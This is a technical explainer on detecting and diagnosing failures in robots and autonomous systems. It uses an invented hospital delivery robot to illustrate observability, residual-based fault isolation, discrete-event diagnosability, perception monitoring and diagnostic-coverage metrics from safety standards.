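# Detectable failure states in robots and autonomous systems: what operators and monitors must be able to observe

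## Faults, failures and the observers who must notice them

A robot is in a failure state from the moment it stops doing what its designers intend, or does something it must not, until someone repairs it or makes it safe. The state is detectable if an observer can measure a change that distinguishes it from normal operation. Most remedies depend on detection, because a robot cannot brake, hand over to a person or call a technician in response to a failure that no person or system has detected. The subject draws on dependable computing, control engineering, safety standards for machines and vehicles, and research on how people supervise automation.

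Failures are common even in robots that do their jobs well. In *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz (2026) analysed operators' reports on 445 dives of Sentry, a deep-sea survey robot. Of those dives, 192 (43.1%) departed from the plan in some way, but only 24 (5.4%) ended in an abort. Often the robot's software or an operator corrected the problem, which required one of them to detect it first. The 43.1% is a generous count because it includes changes of plan forced by weather or a tight schedule. Language models also did the initial sorting of the reports, and the two researchers settled the cases where the models disagreed.

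### A delivery robot in a hospital

The running example is an invented hospital robot, a wheeled cabinet that carries medicines and laboratory specimens between departments. Hospitals are using real ones on more routes, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). Toyota has run 24 of its Potaro robots at one Japanese hospital since May 2023. By January 2026 they had covered 27,000 km with a transport success rate of 99%, according to Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro*. That rate can count a transport as a success even if the robot had a near miss that nobody saw.

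Encoders on the invented robot's wheels send a pulse for each small step of rotation, from which software calculates speed and distance. A lidar measures the distance to walls and obstacles by timing reflected laser light, and a camera faces forward. A bumper switch closes on contact, an emergency-stop relay cuts power to the motors, and a radio link connects the robot to a remote operator. The robot drives at 0.9 m/s. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) assumes the same speed in a simulation based on 33,079 transport requests from a German university hospital, in which people walk at 1.2 m/s. Some real robots are faster. The delivery robot in *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, a study from a Chinese hospital, travels at 2.0 m/s.

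The most obvious hazard is a robot hitting someone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports, includes a case in which a food-delivery robot at Arizona State University abruptly changed direction, knocked over an employee and injured them. A stalled robot can also block a fire door or delay an urgent blood sample. Siwek and Świetlicka's model assumes that specimens have a 25-minute deadline, and that faults affect 2% of missions and take 12 minutes on average to clear. Under these assumptions, an average fault uses about half the time allowed.

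### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides the usual vocabulary. It defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

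Suppose the cable from the robot's wheel encoders has worked loose in its socket. The loose cable is a fault, which stays dormant as long as the contacts still touch. When the robot rolls over the metal strip at a lift door, the contacts start to part and close again, and one pulse in ten goes missing. The fault is now active. It produces an error in memory, where the software records 45 metres travelled when the robot has covered 50. The robot is still in the right corridor, so its service to the hospital has not yet failed. The failure occurs when the robot drives past the laboratory door where it should have stopped.

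The same chain repeats at every level. When the encoder unit fails to deliver its pulses, this is a fault for the positioning software, whose wrong output is a fault for the route planner. Two engineers can therefore call the same event a "failure" and a "fault" and both be right, because they have drawn the boundary of "the system" in different places.

What an observer can detect depends on which side of that boundary the observer is on. Avižienis and colleagues separate a system's external state, which its users can perceive, from its internal state. The wrong figure of 45 metres is part of the internal state. A check inside the robot could find it before any harm, but a nurse in the corridor would see no sign of it until the robot misses the door. Avižienis and colleagues call an error latent when no message or signal indicates it.

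Redundancy can make a fault harder to notice. Where the walls have recognisable features, the robot can match its lidar readings against a stored map and correct the bad distance figure. The delivery succeeds, so nobody learns about the cable. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such masking can conceal a gradual and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. The cable might hang loose for weeks, until the robot enters a long plain corridor where the lidar scans all look alike and can't be used to correct the distance.

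### Where failures enter

Many times a second, a robot senses its surroundings, estimates its own position and that of nearby objects, decides what to do and acts. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), a standard that covers automated driving, uses a "Sense-Plan-Act" model and treats verification of sensing, planning and actuation separately. Estimation should be a separate step because an estimate can be wrong while the robot's internal checks show no fault.

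A sensing failure can be as simple as a smear on the lidar window or a camera that keeps repeating one frame. Estimation fails when the robot's computed position drifts from its real one. *HospitalBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long chains of tasks in a simulated hospital, records this drift in centimetres for each run. This is possible because the simulator has the true position, whereas a robot in a real corridor has only its estimate. Acting, the last step, can fail because a wheel slips on a wet floor or a brake wears out.

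A robot can make poor decisions even when all its parts work. Potaro's earlier software slowed and stopped the robot when someone stood in its path, and computed a new route if the stop lasted. This worked around staff, who stepped aside. But in trial runs around patients, who did not know how the robot would move, Toyota found that patients and the robot often could not pass each other smoothly.

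Because the steps form a loop, a problem in one affects the rest. The invented robot's motor controller also uses the encoder pulses to hold its speed. When one pulse in ten is missing, the measured speed falls, and the controller drives the motors harder until the reading returns to 0.9 m/s. The robot is then actually travelling at 1.0 m/s.

The loose cable is a hardware fault. A software defect is a mistake in the program. On some Sentry dives, for example, duplicate copies of a process kept critical sensor data from reaching the navigation system. Potaro's trouble with patients was neither, since nothing had broken and the code ran as written. ISO uses the term functional insufficiency for shortcomings in a system's specification or in the performance of its parts, and covers faults in a separate series, ISO 26262. A more dangerous example would be a person detector that works as designed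 but misses someone lying on the floor, which a self-test for broken parts would not detect.

How much each kind contributes will vary with the machine and its surroundings. Thierauf and Scheutz found that no single origin (hardware, software, environment or human error) accounted for a majority of the Sentry failures, so a monitor built only for hardware faults would have missed a substantial share of them.

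### Fail-silent components and silent failures

A fail-silent component is designed to stop producing output when it fails, rather than produce wrong output. IEEE's *Failure state* points out that this makes failures easier for downstream components to detect. If a lidar should deliver a scan every tenth of a second and half a second passes without one, a timer is enough to raise the alarm.

A silent failure produces no alarm while the system carries on. In San Francisco in 2023, for instance, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath it. In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues use "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers nothing, and call a failure without a warning "unsignaled".

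The loose encoder cable shows how the first can turn into the second. This simple type of encoder sends pulses only while the wheel turns, so the software cannot distinguish a disconnected encoder from a stationary wheel. Silence helps detection only if it is not also a valid reading. An encoder with its own electronics can avoid this problem by sending a numbered message at fixed intervals, even when the count is zero. A gap in the numbers then points to the cable.

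### Four observers

The robot's own checks have access to internal state and can react within milliseconds, but they share the robot's sensors and its errors. With the loose cable, the commanded and measured speeds are both 0.9 m/s, so a check that compares them detects no fault.

An independent monitor is separate from the software it watches. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, recommends placing a simpler and more analysable "governor" between an unpredictable component, such as a machine-learning classifier, and the rest of the system. It also recommends checks during operation, such as whether the robot stays below a safe speed. Separate software is not enough to make a monitor independent, though. If the delivery robot had a speed monitor with a limit of 0.95 m/s that used the same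 encoders, the monitor would not trip at 1.0 m/s because the encoders' reading would be too low. The monitor would need its own speed sensor to register 1.0 m/s and trip.

The third observer is a human operator, and what they can observe depends on where they are. A safety driver sits inside a test vehicle and feels it swerve. Hospital staff may monitor robots on site. At one hospital run by Scripps, a Californian hospital group, employees with iPads monitor ten meal-delivery carts. Staff also meet a robot at each end of its trip. Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) note in *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* that a robot that travels alone can still need people to load it, confirm receipt or recover a failed mission. A remote operator has only the information that the radio link carries. In the European Union, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery requires that a supervisor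 of autonomous mobile machinery can receive information about the machine remotely, according to HMS Networks, a maker of industrial communication equipment.

The last observer is the investigator, who works after the event from whatever record exists. Thierauf and Scheutz found it hard to establish causes from Sentry's written reports, and argue that doing so generally requires access to the system while it runs. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends planning from the outset to log docking misses, network drops, clock drift and the time each recovery takes.

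The robot with the loose cable now drives down the long plain corridor, where the lidar cannot correct its position. A nurse sees it roll past the laboratory. The remote operator is responsible for catching this failure, but the operator's map is drawn from the robot's own position estimate and shows the robot five metres short of the door and moving normally. The robot's checks have detected nothing wrong. Months later, an investigator with a log of estimated positions would see an ordinary approach to the laboratory, while one with time-stamped camera frames could see that the robot passed the door too early.

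Real robots produce such splits too. *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* (2021) describes 432 test runs of a robot arm that brings a cup to the user's mouth, two of which failed. In one, the tracking system lost the user, and the arm aborted the delivery and returned to its starting position. In the other, the user tilted their head back and the cup touched their chin. The user could feel the contact, but whatever the robot's sensors picked up did not trigger a stop, and the arm kept going and pushed the user backwards.

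### Misses and false alarms

Any observer can fail to raise an alarm when a failure occurs (a miss) or raise one when nothing is wrong (a false alarm). In an automatic monitor, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Many monitors compute a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value that a model or another sensor predicts, and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold.

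A monitor can compare the distance travelled as measured by the encoders with the distance measured by the lidar, in a corridor where the lidar works well. With the loose cable, the two measurements diverge by 10 centimetres every second. A threshold of 5 centimetres catches the fault in half a second, but it may also trip whenever a wheel slips on a wet floor. A threshold of one metre avoids these false alarms but takes ten seconds to catch the fault, during which the robot travels ten metres.

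When faults are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 missions have a fault, the 2% rate that Siwek and Świetlicka assume, and that a monitor catches 18 of them but also gives a false alarm on 5% of the healthy missions. The operator then receives 67 alarms, 49 of them false. Although this monitor catches 90% of the faults, nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false, and people learn to discount a device like that.

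Calling a fault "detectable" is therefore incomplete without saying who or what can detect it, from what signal, how soon, and with what rates of misses and false alarms. The nurse could see that the robot had missed the door, but no hospital can count on a nurse being there. The time to detection matters because the robot travels another metre down the corridor each second. The description should also say whether the signal identifies which fault occurred, a property engineers call diagnosability. For example, a growing gap between encoder and lidar distances could mean a loose cable or a worn tyre, which need different repairs. If the robot overwrites its raw sensor data at the end of every shift, a technician who starts work the next morning may have no way to tell which one caused the gap.

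## Formal definitions of detectable and diagnosable failure

Engineers can often calculate, before building a robot, whether its sensors could reveal a given fault and whether the readings could distinguish that fault from others. The definitions behind these calculations come from control theory, which describes a machine by quantities that vary continuously, such as speed, and from computer science, which describes it by separate events, such as a wire breaking or a robot leaving its dock.

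### Observability

Rudolf Kálmán, a Hungarian-American engineer, introduced the idea of observability in 1960. A system is observable if its outputs over a finite time, together with the commands it received, are enough to determine its whole internal state. For a linear system, there is a short test. Such a system has the form

$$\dot{x} = Ax + Bu, \qquad y = Cx,$$

where $x$ lists the $n$ numbers that make up the state, $u$ the commands and $y$ the sensor readings. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ how the commands change it, and $C$ how the readings depend on it. The system is observable if and only if the matrix

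$$\begin{pmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

has rank $n$, which means that $n$ of its rows are linearly independent. Roughly, the rows of $C$ stand for the readings themselves and the rows of $CA$ for how fast the readings change.

For the delivery robot in a straight corridor, the state is its position and speed, and a motor command sets its acceleration, so $n = 2$ and $A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$. If the lidar measures position, then $C = (1 \;\; 0)$, $CA = (0 \;\; 1)$, and the rank is 2. The state is observable because the speed follows from how the position changes. If the robot has only its wheel encoders, which measure speed, then $C = (0 \;\; 1)$, $CA = (0 \;\; 0)$, and the rank is 1. The state is not observable because the software can add up the distance travelled but cannot determine where the robot started.

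The rank test assumes that $A$ and $C$ are correct, but a fault can make them wrong. Suppose a technician loads a map with the wrong origin, so that every lidar position is too high by a constant $b$. Treating $b$ as a third part of the state gives $C = (1 \;\; 0 \;\; 1)$, $CA = (0 \;\; 1 \;\; 0)$ and $CA^2 = (0 \;\; 0 \;\; 0)$. These rows have rank 2, but observability requires rank 3. A robot at 20 metres with a 2-metre map error and a robot at 22 metres with a correct map produce the same readings under every possible command. A monitor limited to these readings therefore cannot detect the bad map, even though the healthy robot's state is observable.

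The reverse also happens. A robot with two speed sensors and no position sensor has an unobservable position, but a disagreement between the two sensors still reveals a fault. (Control theorists also use the word "detectable", for systems in which any part of the state hidden from the outputs dies away by itself. That property is unrelated to the detection of faults.)

### Residuals and fault signatures

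In symbols, with $y$ for a reading, $\hat{y}$ for its predicted value and $\tau$ for the threshold, a residual and its alarm are

$$r(t) = y(t) - \hat{y}(t), \qquad \text{alarm if } |r(t)| > \tau.$$

With the loose cable, the robot travels at 1.0 m/s while its encoders read 0.9 m/s. In a corridor with recognisable features, the lidar also measures the speed, giving 1.0 m/s. The residual is −0.1 m/s, and its magnitude exceeds the threshold of 0.05 m/s, so the monitor detects a fault. But the two readings would be the same if the robot were travelling at 0.9 m/s with healthy encoders and a lidar that read 0.1 m/s too high. The monitor has therefore detected a fault but not isolated it (the engineering term for locating a fault).

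Software can also estimate speed from how far features shift between camera frames, and here the camera also gives 1.0 m/s. With this third measurement, there are three residuals, and each sensor produces a different pattern of alarms when it alone fails. This pattern is called the fault's signature.

| Failed sensor | Encoder − lidar | Encoder − camera | Lidar − camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | alarm | alarm | none |
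| Lidar | alarm | none | alarm |
| Camera | none | alarm | alarm |

The readings of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 match the first row, so the encoder is at fault, provided only one sensor has failed. Suppose instead that the lidar and camera speeds both come from a computer whose clock runs 10% slow, while the encoder unit times its own pulses. The robot travels at 0.9 m/s, but the computer calculates 1.0 m/s from both sensors. The signature is the same, so a technician who trusts it will replace a good encoder. If two sensors fail by different amounts, all three residuals can trigger alarms, which shows that at least two have failed but not which two.

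The sign of a residual can also help distinguish faults. Missing pulses make the encoder read low, while a worn tyre makes it read high because a smaller wheel turns more often per metre. A monitor that records only the size of the gap between encoder and lidar therefore can't distinguish these two faults. The sign won't separate wear from slip, though, because a wheel that slips under power also makes the encoder read high.

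Small faults may not produce the patterns in the table. If the encoder loses one pulse in thirty, the residuals are about 0.03 m/s, which is below the threshold. When the residuals are near the threshold, noise can push one over it and leave the other below, giving a pattern that matches no row.

### Diagnosability

A broken wire or a jammed valve can be described as an event. In *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*, Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996) represent a machine as a set of states linked by events, using definitions they published in 1995. An observer can detect some events, such as commands and changes in sensor readings. Failures are among the unobservable events, so the observer has to infer them from the observable ones.

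To build the model, engineers first diagram the normal and failed states of each component, including any sensor that can fail. They then combine the diagrams so that an event shared by two components happens in both at once. A table called the sensor map lists what every sensor reads in each combined state. If a hidden event changes a reading, they add that change to the model as an observable event.

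Let $L$ be the set of all event sequences that the machine can produce, and let $P$ delete the unobservable events from a sequence, leaving what the observer receives. A failure $f$ is diagnosable if there is a number $n$ such that, for every sequence $s$ in $L$ that ends with $f$ and every possible continuation $t$ of at least $n$ events,

$$w \in L \ \text{ and } \ P(w) = P(st) \quad \Rightarrow \quad f \in w.$$

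In words, once $n$ more events have followed the failure, no failure-free run could have produced the same observations. This must hold for every continuation, so a failure that is usually but not always detectable does not meet the condition. The definition assumes that the machine never halts and never runs forever without producing an observable event.

*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, restates diagnosability in terms of knowledge. A system is diagnosable if, whenever an error occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred. The notes give four toy systems that emit a regular signal $p$, three of which are described here. In the first, an error leads to a different signal, $r$, two steps later, so it is diagnosable. In the second, $p$ continues unchanged after the error, so no observer can ever know that it occurred. In the third, the error suppresses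 a single $p$ and leaves no other trace, but an observer who counts time steps can notice the gap.

Bollig's fourth system always switches to $r$ after an error but may take any finite time to do so. The observer will eventually know about the error, but not by any fixed deadline. A robot behaves this way if it uploads its fault log at its next docking and has no limit on how long it may stay out. Both fail the 1995 definition, which requires the same bound $n$ in all cases.

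### A diagnoser for the bumper switch

A diagnoser is a machine, built from the model, that receives the observable events and keeps a list of every state the robot could be in, each marked with whether the failure has happened. In a small model of the delivery robot's bumper switch, the robot alternates between its dock and its route, and reports "depart" and "arrive". The wire to the bumper may break while the robot drives, and this event is unobservable. If the robot touches something while the wire is intact, it reports "contact" and stops. If the wire is broken, the robot keeps pushing until the motor current rises and it reports "stall". After either report, staff return it to the dock.

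| Latest event | Possible states | Has the wire broken? |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | docked, intact | no |
| depart | driving, intact; or driving, broken | unknown |
| arrive | docked, intact; or docked, broken | unknown |
| depart | driving, intact; or driving, broken | unknown |
| contact | docked, intact | no |
| stall | docked, broken | yes |

A robot that touches nothing produces "depart, arrive, depart, arrive" for as long as it runs, and the diagnoser alternates between two uncertain lists. Sampath and colleagues call this an indeterminate cycle, meaning that the model contains a healthy loop and a failed loop that generate the same observations. For any $n$, a robot with a broken wire could make $n$ moves without a collision, so the break is not diagnosable, even though a collision would reveal it at once. A failure is diagnosable exactly when the diagnoser contains no indeterminate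 cycle for it. A repeating sequence of uncertain lists is an indeterminate cycle only if the model also contains a failed run that can keep following it.

Adding a plate to the dock that presses the bumper after every arrival removes the cycle. An intact switch then reports "contact" after each arrival, and a timer reports when that signal is missing, so the diagnoser identifies a broken wire within two events of the break.

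### Failures that show only in use

The same theory has a weaker version of the property, I-diagnosability, for parts that may sit idle. It pairs each failure with one or more observable indicator events, usually commands that put the part to use. If an indicator occurs after the failure, the observer must be able to identify the failure within $n$ events of that indicator. Runs in which no indicator follows the failure do not violate the property.

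Sampath and colleagues model a small heating and ventilation system with a pump, a valve and a controller. A pressure sensor monitors the pump, and a flow sensor monitors the valve. If the valve sticks closed, the sensors read the same as they would for a healthy closed valve, since neither lets anything through. If the controller never orders the valve to open, the readings never differ. The failure is therefore undiagnosable under the strict definition, and better pressure and flow sensors would not help. The test is more useful when the order to open serves as the indicator. Once the controller has ordered the valve to open and started the pump, positive pressure without flow shows that the valve has stuck.

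Their sensor map also shows that one failure can mask another. If the pump has failed off, the sensors read "no pressure, no flow" whether the valve is open or stuck, so commanding the valve to open doesn't help determine its state.

If the hospital robot pressed its bumper against the dock only when a technician commanded it, the broken wire would be I-diagnosable but not diagnosable, because the technician might never give the command. Settling for I-diagnosability is reasonable for a heating valve but harder to accept for a bumper, where the fault can stay undetected until the switch is first needed, which may be when the robot hits someone's leg.

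Both definitions also assume a single observer who receives every observable event immediately. In a hospital, the robot's computer receives some events and the remote operator's station receives others, with a radio link between them. *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments* (2026) extends the theory to several observers whose messages arrive late. If the observers can diagnose a failure within $K$ steps without exchanging messages, they can also diagnose it with delayed messages. If they can diagnose it with delayed messages, so can a single observer who receives every observable event immediately. The converses do not hold, so a proof based on the robot's complete event log does not show that a remote operator with a slow link could make the diagnosis.

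### Diagnostic graphs for perception

Perception software, which turns sensor data into a list of nearby objects, is hard to reduce to a handful of events. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes an approach based on 1960s work by Preparata, Metze and Chien on computers that test one another. In this model, a test run by a healthy processor always gives the correct result, while a test run by a faulty one may be right or wrong. A system needs at least $2t + 1$ processors to guarantee that the test results identify every faulty one when up to $t$ are faulty. If half of $2t$ processors were faulty, each half could pass its own members and fail the other half, so the results would not show which half was faulty. In the smallest case, three units, such as speed sensors, are enough to locate one fault.

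To diagnose up to $t$ faulty units, a system needs at least $2t + 1$ units, each tested by at least $t$ others, and must meet a further condition on groups of units. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone give an example with five processors in a ring, where 1 tests 2, 2 tests 3, and so on until 5 tests 1. Suppose 5's test of 1 fails and every other test passes. If at most one processor is faulty, it must be 1. If two may be faulty, 2 could also be faulty, because only 1 tested it. The ring has enough units to diagnose two faults, but each unit has only one tester instead of the required two.

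*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) adapts this to self-driving cars with a diagnostic graph, which links each possible failure, such as "the camera detector missed an obstacle", to the tests that could reveal it. A typical test compares the obstacles found by two detectors and fails if the lists differ. One algorithm looks for the smallest set of failures that explains all the test results. Another uses a factor graph to learn from data how often each test misses a failure or gives a false alarm, and looks for the most probable set of failures.

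They applied this to version 7 of Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, in a simulator that supplies the true positions of all objects. The monitored part has one detector each for lidar, camera and radar, and a module that fuses their results. Each of these four components can miss an obstacle, report one that isn't there, misplace one by more than 2.5 metres, or misclassify one. Eighteen tests compare the components' outputs in pairs.

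The number of simultaneous failures that the graph is guaranteed to identify depends on how reliable the tests are. If a test always fails when any failure it covers is present, the number is five. It drops to three if a test may pass only when all the failures it covers are present, as when two detectors miss the same pedestrian. If a test may pass whenever any failure is present, the number is zero. Antonante and colleagues describe this last kind of test as the easiest to build in practice, and they assumed it when they ran the smallest-set algorithm.

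The measured results are therefore more informative than the guarantees. On 165 test snapshots, the factor graph correctly classified 93.30% of the possible failures as present or absent. A much simpler rule, which attributes the error to whichever detector the designer ranks as less reliable, reached 92.39%. High accuracy is fairly easy to reach because most possible failures are absent at any moment. The factor graph's precision was 85.22%, so about one in seven reported failures was wrong, and its recall was 67.12%, so it missed about a third of the actual failures.

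When the task was only to decide whether anything had failed, the simple rules were right 89.09% of the time and the factor graph 76.67%. The simple rules raise an alarm as soon as one test fails, while the factor graph sometimes treats a failed test as a false alarm. An engineer might reasonably use a simple rule to trigger braking and the factor graph to help find the cause afterwards.

In another scenario, which was not part of the algorithm's training, a deer crossed the road. The radar detected it but the camera and lidar detectors missed it, and the mismatch raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 m/s, the simulated car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs in varied light and weather, the average warning was 7.54 seconds and there were no false alarms. In the first run, however, the alarm stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field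 of view. The camera and lidar detectors both still missed the deer, so there was no mismatch between their outputs.

### Diagnosis without spare sensors

More recent work tries to isolate faults where there is no second sensor to compare. Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*, simulated a spacecraft that navigates around an asteroid with one camera. They considered three faults: a scene that moves too fast, a damaged lens and a view with too little visible detail. Instead of comparing cameras, the method computes six measures from the one it has, including image sharpness and the number of features detected. It predicts how these measures $r$ would be distributed under each fault $i$, given the spacecraft's motion $u$, and updates the weight $w_i$ of each fault as results arrive:

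$$w_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{w_i \, p(r \mid u, i)}{\sum_j w_j \, p(r \mid u, j)}.$$

The spacecraft can also turn slightly to make the causes easier to separate. The software searches for a manoeuvre that makes the predicted measures for each fault differ most from those for the other faults and for normal operation, with a penalty for leaving the planned path. The hospital robot could similarly turn away from a blank wall. If the wall caused the missing detail, the detail should return, whereas a damaged lens would still spoil the image.

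Every method that Han and colleagues tried, including fixed thresholds, isolated severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the version that chose its own manoeuvres isolated mild ones. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time, and it drew its predictions from 30 simulated scenarios per fault, so the results provide little evidence yet of how it would perform on a real camera with two faults.

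### Failures missing from the model

All these guarantees hold only for failures included in the model. If the bumper switch jams closed, for example, it may report "contact" before the robot leaves its dock, which the model does not allow. The diagnoser's list of possible states then becomes empty, which a programmer can treat as an alarm. A seized wheel bearing causes a worse error, because it raises the motor current and triggers "stall", and the diagnoser wrongly reports a broken bumper wire as a certainty. Han and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because the weights of the three listed faults always add up to one. If an unlisted fault sets off the alarm, the method will attribute it to whichever listed fault fits best.

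Antonante and colleagues argue in the 2022 paper that this assumption is not restrictive, because designers can find failure modes through a hazard analysis and can always add a generic "unknown failure mode" to any module. But adding this mode does not create a test for it. If no test covers it and nothing links it to the other failure modes, the test results are the same whether or not it is present, and the number of failures that the graph can identify for certain falls to zero.

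Some checks need no description of the failure. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes consistency-based diagnosis, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter formalised in logic. The engineer models only correct behaviour and treats any conflict with the observations as evidence of a fault, including kinds of fault nobody has seen before. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components that, if assumed faulty, removes the conflict. If the encoder reads 0.9 m/s and the lidar and camera both read 1.0 m/s, one diagnosis contains only the encoder. Another contains both the lidar and the camera, because assuming that only one of them is faulty leaves a conflict. The method therefore keeps the slow-clock explanation open, whereas the table of single-fault signatures would have ruled it out.

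The deer example supports this reply. The test that raised the alarm compared the obstacles detected by the camera and the radar, and used no theory of why a camera might miss a deer. The objection therefore applies more strongly to isolation than to detection, because a monitor can detect a conflict without knowing its cause, but can identify the cause only with some account of what could have failed. Detection still requires a conflict, and there was none during the few metres in which both remaining detectors missed the deer.

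Methods that learn more of the model from data still rely on assumptions. *Data Driven Diagnosis for Large Cyber-Physical-Systems with Minimal Prior Information* (2025) traces symptoms back through a graph of causes to the subsystem where the problem began, without requiring an engineer to list every failure. The method should succeed if the symptoms are detected accurately and the graph captures the real causal links well enough.

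Engineers can test some of this by injecting faults. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) offers a toolkit that corrupts recorded sensor data, and matches types of fault to types of check. For example, comparing sensors is suited to calibration errors, and checking timestamps and frame order is suited to stale or missing frames. The severity settings are not calibrated against real faults, so the results show how sensitive a monitor is but do not provide a safety figure. A diagnosis system trained on injected faults still needs validation on data from sensors that actually degraded.

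## How much must be detected, and how quickly

A robot's checks catch some failures and miss others, and designers need a figure for the proportion. The usual measure is diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that automatic checks detect:

$$DC = \frac{\lambda_{DD}}{\lambda_{DD} + \lambda_{DU}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a failure rate, usually per hour, and the subscripts stand for "dangerous, detected" and "dangerous, undetected". A failure is dangerous if it can keep a safety function, such as an emergency stop, from working. Failures that only stop the robot count as safe, and the formula excludes them.

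ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related control systems of machines, sorts coverage into four bands.

| Diagnostic coverage | Band |
|---|---|
| below 60% | none |
| 60% to below 90% | low |
| 90% to below 99% | medium |
| 99% or more | high |

*Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) gives these bands for the 2015 edition, and *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) gives the same ones for the 2023 edition. The standard's simplified method uses only the lower end of each band, so a design with 89% coverage is treated as having 60%. The top band starts at 99% because an analyst cannot always show that every conceivable dangerous failure is detectable, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), an overview from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

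### Counting failures part by part

The coverage figure comes from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). An engineer lists every part, the ways it can fail and how often each failure happens. For each failure, the engineer works out the effect on the machine and whether an automatic check would detect it.

The delivery robot's emergency-stop relay is a small example. Its contacts carry the motors' power and stay closed only while current flows through a coil. Each time the robot docks, its computer switches the coil off, waits one second, and checks that there is no voltage at the motors. The failure rates below are invented.

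| Failure | Effect | Failures per billion hours | Does the docking check detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts weld together | Motors keep their power | 650 | yes |
| Coil's electronic switch sticks on | Motors keep their power | 250 | yes |
| Contacts open half a second late | Robot stops too late | 100 | no |
| Coil breaks | Robot stops | 500 | not needed (safe) |

The rates of the three dangerous failures add up to 1,000 per billion hours, or $10^{-6}$ per hour. The check detects 900 of every 1,000 dangerous failures, so its coverage is 90%. It misses the late opening because it runs only after a full second.

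Such figures look more exact than they are. The failure rates usually come from handbooks, and engineers often estimate the share of faults detected from the standard's list of typical checks. Hauke and colleagues warn that the share some checks detect depends heavily on the application. For example, if designers rely on the machine's normal work to reveal a fault, that share can be anywhere from 0% to 99%.

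For a chain of parts, engineers average the parts' coverage, weighting each part by its dangerous failure rate. Lundteigen works through a switch with 60% coverage and a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) with 75%. The contactor fails about ten times as often as the switch, so the average is 73.6%. Because coverage is a ratio, it can fall even when a design gets safer. If the designer replaced the contactor with one that failed a tenth as often as the original, the undetected failure rate would fall by more than three-quarters, but average coverage would drop to about 68%.

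### The car industry's two metrics

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, ranks safety requirements for a vehicle's electronics from level A to level D, the strictest. It uses two ratios to judge hardware. The single-point fault metric deals with faults that cause danger by themselves, such as a motor controller that jams at full speed:

$$SPFM = 1 - \frac{\sum(\lambda_{SPF} + \lambda_{RF})}{\sum \lambda}$$

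$\lambda_{SPF}$ covers single-point faults, which have no check, and $\lambda_{RF}$ covers residual faults, the portion that an existing check misses. The denominator is the total failure rate of the safety-related hardware, including safe failures. *ACCESS* (2024) describes software that recalculates this metric whenever an engineer changes the FMEDA and warns if the design misses its target.

The second ratio deals with latent faults, which do harm only in combination with another fault. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a latent fault as one that neither a safety mechanism detects nor the driver perceives within a set time. The latent fault metric is

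$$LFM = 1 - \frac{\sum\lambda_{latent}}{\sum(\lambda - \lambda_{SPF} - \lambda_{RF})}$$

*SG- Safety Goal*, a blog post on the standard, lists single-point targets of 90%, 97% and 99% for levels B, C and D. The latent targets are 60%, 80% and 90%.

A robot can drive safely for months with a welded stop relay, because the relay matters only after something else has gone wrong. The relay's undetected failures are therefore latent, and its latent fault metric is $1 - 100/1{,}500$, or 93%. Its diagnostic coverage is $1 - 100/1{,}000$, or 90%, because that ratio leaves out the 500 safe failures. Anyone comparing two products' percentages needs to know which ratio each maker used.

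### The chance that the relay is dead

Neither percentage gives the chance that the emergency stop will fail when someone presses it, because that chance also depends on how long a failure can go undetected. Suppose a technician tests the relay once a year by pressing the emergency stop and timing how long the motors keep their power.

Lundteigen, in *Reliability Analysis*, derives the answer. Just after a successful test, the chance that the relay has an undetected failure is zero. It then grows as $1 - e^{-\lambda_{DU}t}$, which is very nearly $\lambda_{DU}t$ when the product is small. The average over the test interval $\tau$ is

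$$PFD = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda_{DU}\,t\,dt = \frac{\lambda_{DU}\,\tau}{2}$$

where PFD stands for "probability of failure on demand". With 90% coverage, $\lambda_{DU}$ is $10^{-7}$ per hour, and a year has 8,760 hours. The result is $10^{-7} \times 8{,}760 / 2$, or about 0.00044, which is one chance in 2,300. Without the docking check, all $10^{-6}$ failures per hour stay hidden until the yearly test, and the chance rises to 0.0044, or one in 230.

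The failures that the check does detect add only about 0.00000015 if a trip lasts 20 minutes, because a relay that welds during the trip stays undetected for ten minutes on average.

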